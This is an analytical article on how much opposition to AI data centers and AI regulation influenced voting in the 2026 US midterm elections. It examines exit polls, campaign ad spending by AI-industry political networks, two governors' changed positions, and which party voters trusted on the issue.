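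The exit poll question differs in subject as well as format. It was about data centers, which people can oppose without having a view on how the government should regulate AI. None of these polls asked how much AI regulation affected people's votes. The closest evidence comes from Cygnal, whose respondents named AI companies and data centers along with health insurers and drug companies when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, though people can want tougher treatment of an industry without basing their vote on it.

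### What the exit polls say about votes

CBS News (2026) reports that most voters who opposed data centers backed Democrats, and it concludes that this opposition helped Democratic candidates. It also reports that, in Ohio's Senate race, opponents of local data centers voted for the Democrat, Sherrod Brown, who won.

This would have happened even if data centers had changed nobody's vote, because Democrats were already more likely to oppose them. If a state had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, everyone voted for their own party, and opposition matched APPC's summer figures (69 percent among Democrats and 54 percent among Republicans), Democratic candidates would get 56 percent of the votes cast by data center opponents (69 divided by 123).

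Most people who called themselves Republicans also opposed a new data center in their area, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, so for most of them the issue did not outweigh party. A small number may still have switched or stayed home because of it, which can be enough to decide a close race. To find them, a pollster would have to compare people who voted the same way in 2024 but had different opinions of data centers.

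This problem did not arise in the 41 local ballot contests on data centers, because voters did not have to weigh the issue against party or anything else. For the same reason, the results are weak evidence of how much the issue matters to voters compared with other concerns.

### Rival readings of the election

Reason comes closest to attributing the result to data centers. It argues that voters hostile to data centers punished President Trump, perhaps the only national politician who had spoken well of the facilities. But it also says it is "silly" to attribute such large Democratic margins to one issue when Republicans were unpopular on almost everything.

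Other factors better explain the size of the victory. CBS News (2026) found that the economic issues that had helped elect Trump in 2024 hurt his party in 2026. Navigator Research's *A Winning Democratic Focus Attracted New and Old Voters Alike* (2026), a poll of 3,000 midterm voters, does not include AI among its main findings. The main reasons voters gave for opposing Republicans were that they seemed to be "yes men" to Trump and wanted to cut programs that working families depend on.

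The geography of the result also counts against a large effect. Grossmann (2026), in *Turnout and the uniform partisan swing*, observes that Democrats gained ground nearly everywhere and that few politicians did much better or worse than their party. If data centers had moved many votes, Democrats would probably have gained more where developers were building them. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, three centers of construction, on platforms that included hard-line positions on data centers. But a party gaining everywhere will also gain in those states. A uniform swing does not rule out an effect that was the same across the country, such as one caused by anger about electricity prices.

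*Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Huddleston and Gardner, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, separates AI's role in the campaign from its role in voters' decisions and on the ballot, and from what the results mean for AI policy. This is useful because an issue can be prominent in a campaign, and change what politicians do afterward, without deciding many votes.

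Nick Penniman, the founder of the political reform group Issue One, thinks the country is only at the beginning of AI "driving election cycles," and compares the backlash to the conflicts that followed the Industrial Revolution. The rise Navigator found in its question about priorities fits his view. But he is forecasting future elections, so AI could change few votes in 2026 without proving him wrong.

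Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas, Michigan and several congressional districts, said voters felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, but were not angry about any one thing AI was doing. Younger union members in Michigan worried about the careers they were just starting. If he is right, a question that lists AI as a separate issue will miss some of its influence, because people will describe the same unease as worry about jobs or the economy. His evidence is what he heard during campaigns, so it cannot show how many voters felt this way.

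### What campaigns spent, and on what

Leading the Future is a political network backed by well-known technology investors and by Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. According to Mills, the network said at its launch in August 2025 that it had about $100 million in backing. Its affiliated groups supported candidates from both parties. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that Leading the Future and a rival network, Public First, spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, but that their television and digital ads largely avoided the subject of AI.

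This suggests that the networks' strategists thought other subjects would win more votes, but it does not show that voters were indifferent to AI. A group that wants light regulation has good reason not to mention AI if most people want more regulation, and both networks could achieve their aims by helping friendly candidates win on any issue.

Other groups did campaign on AI. Guardrails Alliance, which favors regulation, ran ads against candidates from both parties in Arizona, Montana, North Carolina and California. A Democratic group, Tomorrow Together, attacked Republicans' record on AI in four states.

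Candidates and their allies also spent $311 million on ads that mentioned AI data centers, in 137 races across 42 states, according to figures from the ad-tracking firm AdImpact reported in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Democrats accounted for $234 million and Republicans for $71 million. The total presumably includes the full cost of ads that mention data centers only once among several complaints, so it overstates how much campaigns spent on the issue itself.

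Campaigns spend money on messages they expect to work, but they can be wrong. Just before the election, strategists from both parties told the New York Post that messages against data centers were doing poorly with voters. Reason also reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. It suggests that Republicans had turned against data centers too, which left Democrats with less of a contrast to offer. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more likely to run such ads. Comparing candidates cannot distinguish these explanations from the possibility that the ads simply failed.

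### Two governors who changed course

Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania had both welcomed data centers but became more skeptical as the election approached. Mamo took their shifts as signs of growing public resistance, though he acknowledged he had not seen their private polling.

The governors' changes of position are decent evidence of what they thought voters wanted, but poor evidence that the issue decides elections. Abbott, a Republican, lost and Shapiro, a Democrat, won, as one would expect from the national swing toward Democrats, whatever they did about data centers. Voters who cared about the issue could also choose Abbott's opponent, who promised to go further than he had. Nobody knows how either governor would have done without changing course.

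### Whether one party can own the issue

Polls in September gave conflicting results on which party had the advantage on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that Republicans had a small lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant lead for Democrats. In the Associated Press poll that month, the most common answer was that neither party deserved more trust.

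Democrats may have done better on data centers. NJTODAY.NEWS describes a post-election Hart Research survey, limited to battleground districts, in which voters preferred Democrats on the issue by 21 points. Neither party had led in August. These voters also said, by 56 to 20 percent, that Trump and the Republicans put data centers ahead of the American people. The figures come from Climate Power, an advocacy group that wants Democrats to require clean energy for data centers.

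Even if the lead is real, it may not extend to AI in general. Voters in the same survey blamed data centers more than anything else for higher energy prices, so Democrats may have gained from a dispute about electricity bills. The lead also may not last. Nathaniel Persily, the Stanford law professor, said that Democrats and Republicans had voted much alike in the places that restricted data centers. Republican politicians who want to support such restrictions would therefore have many of their own voters' support.
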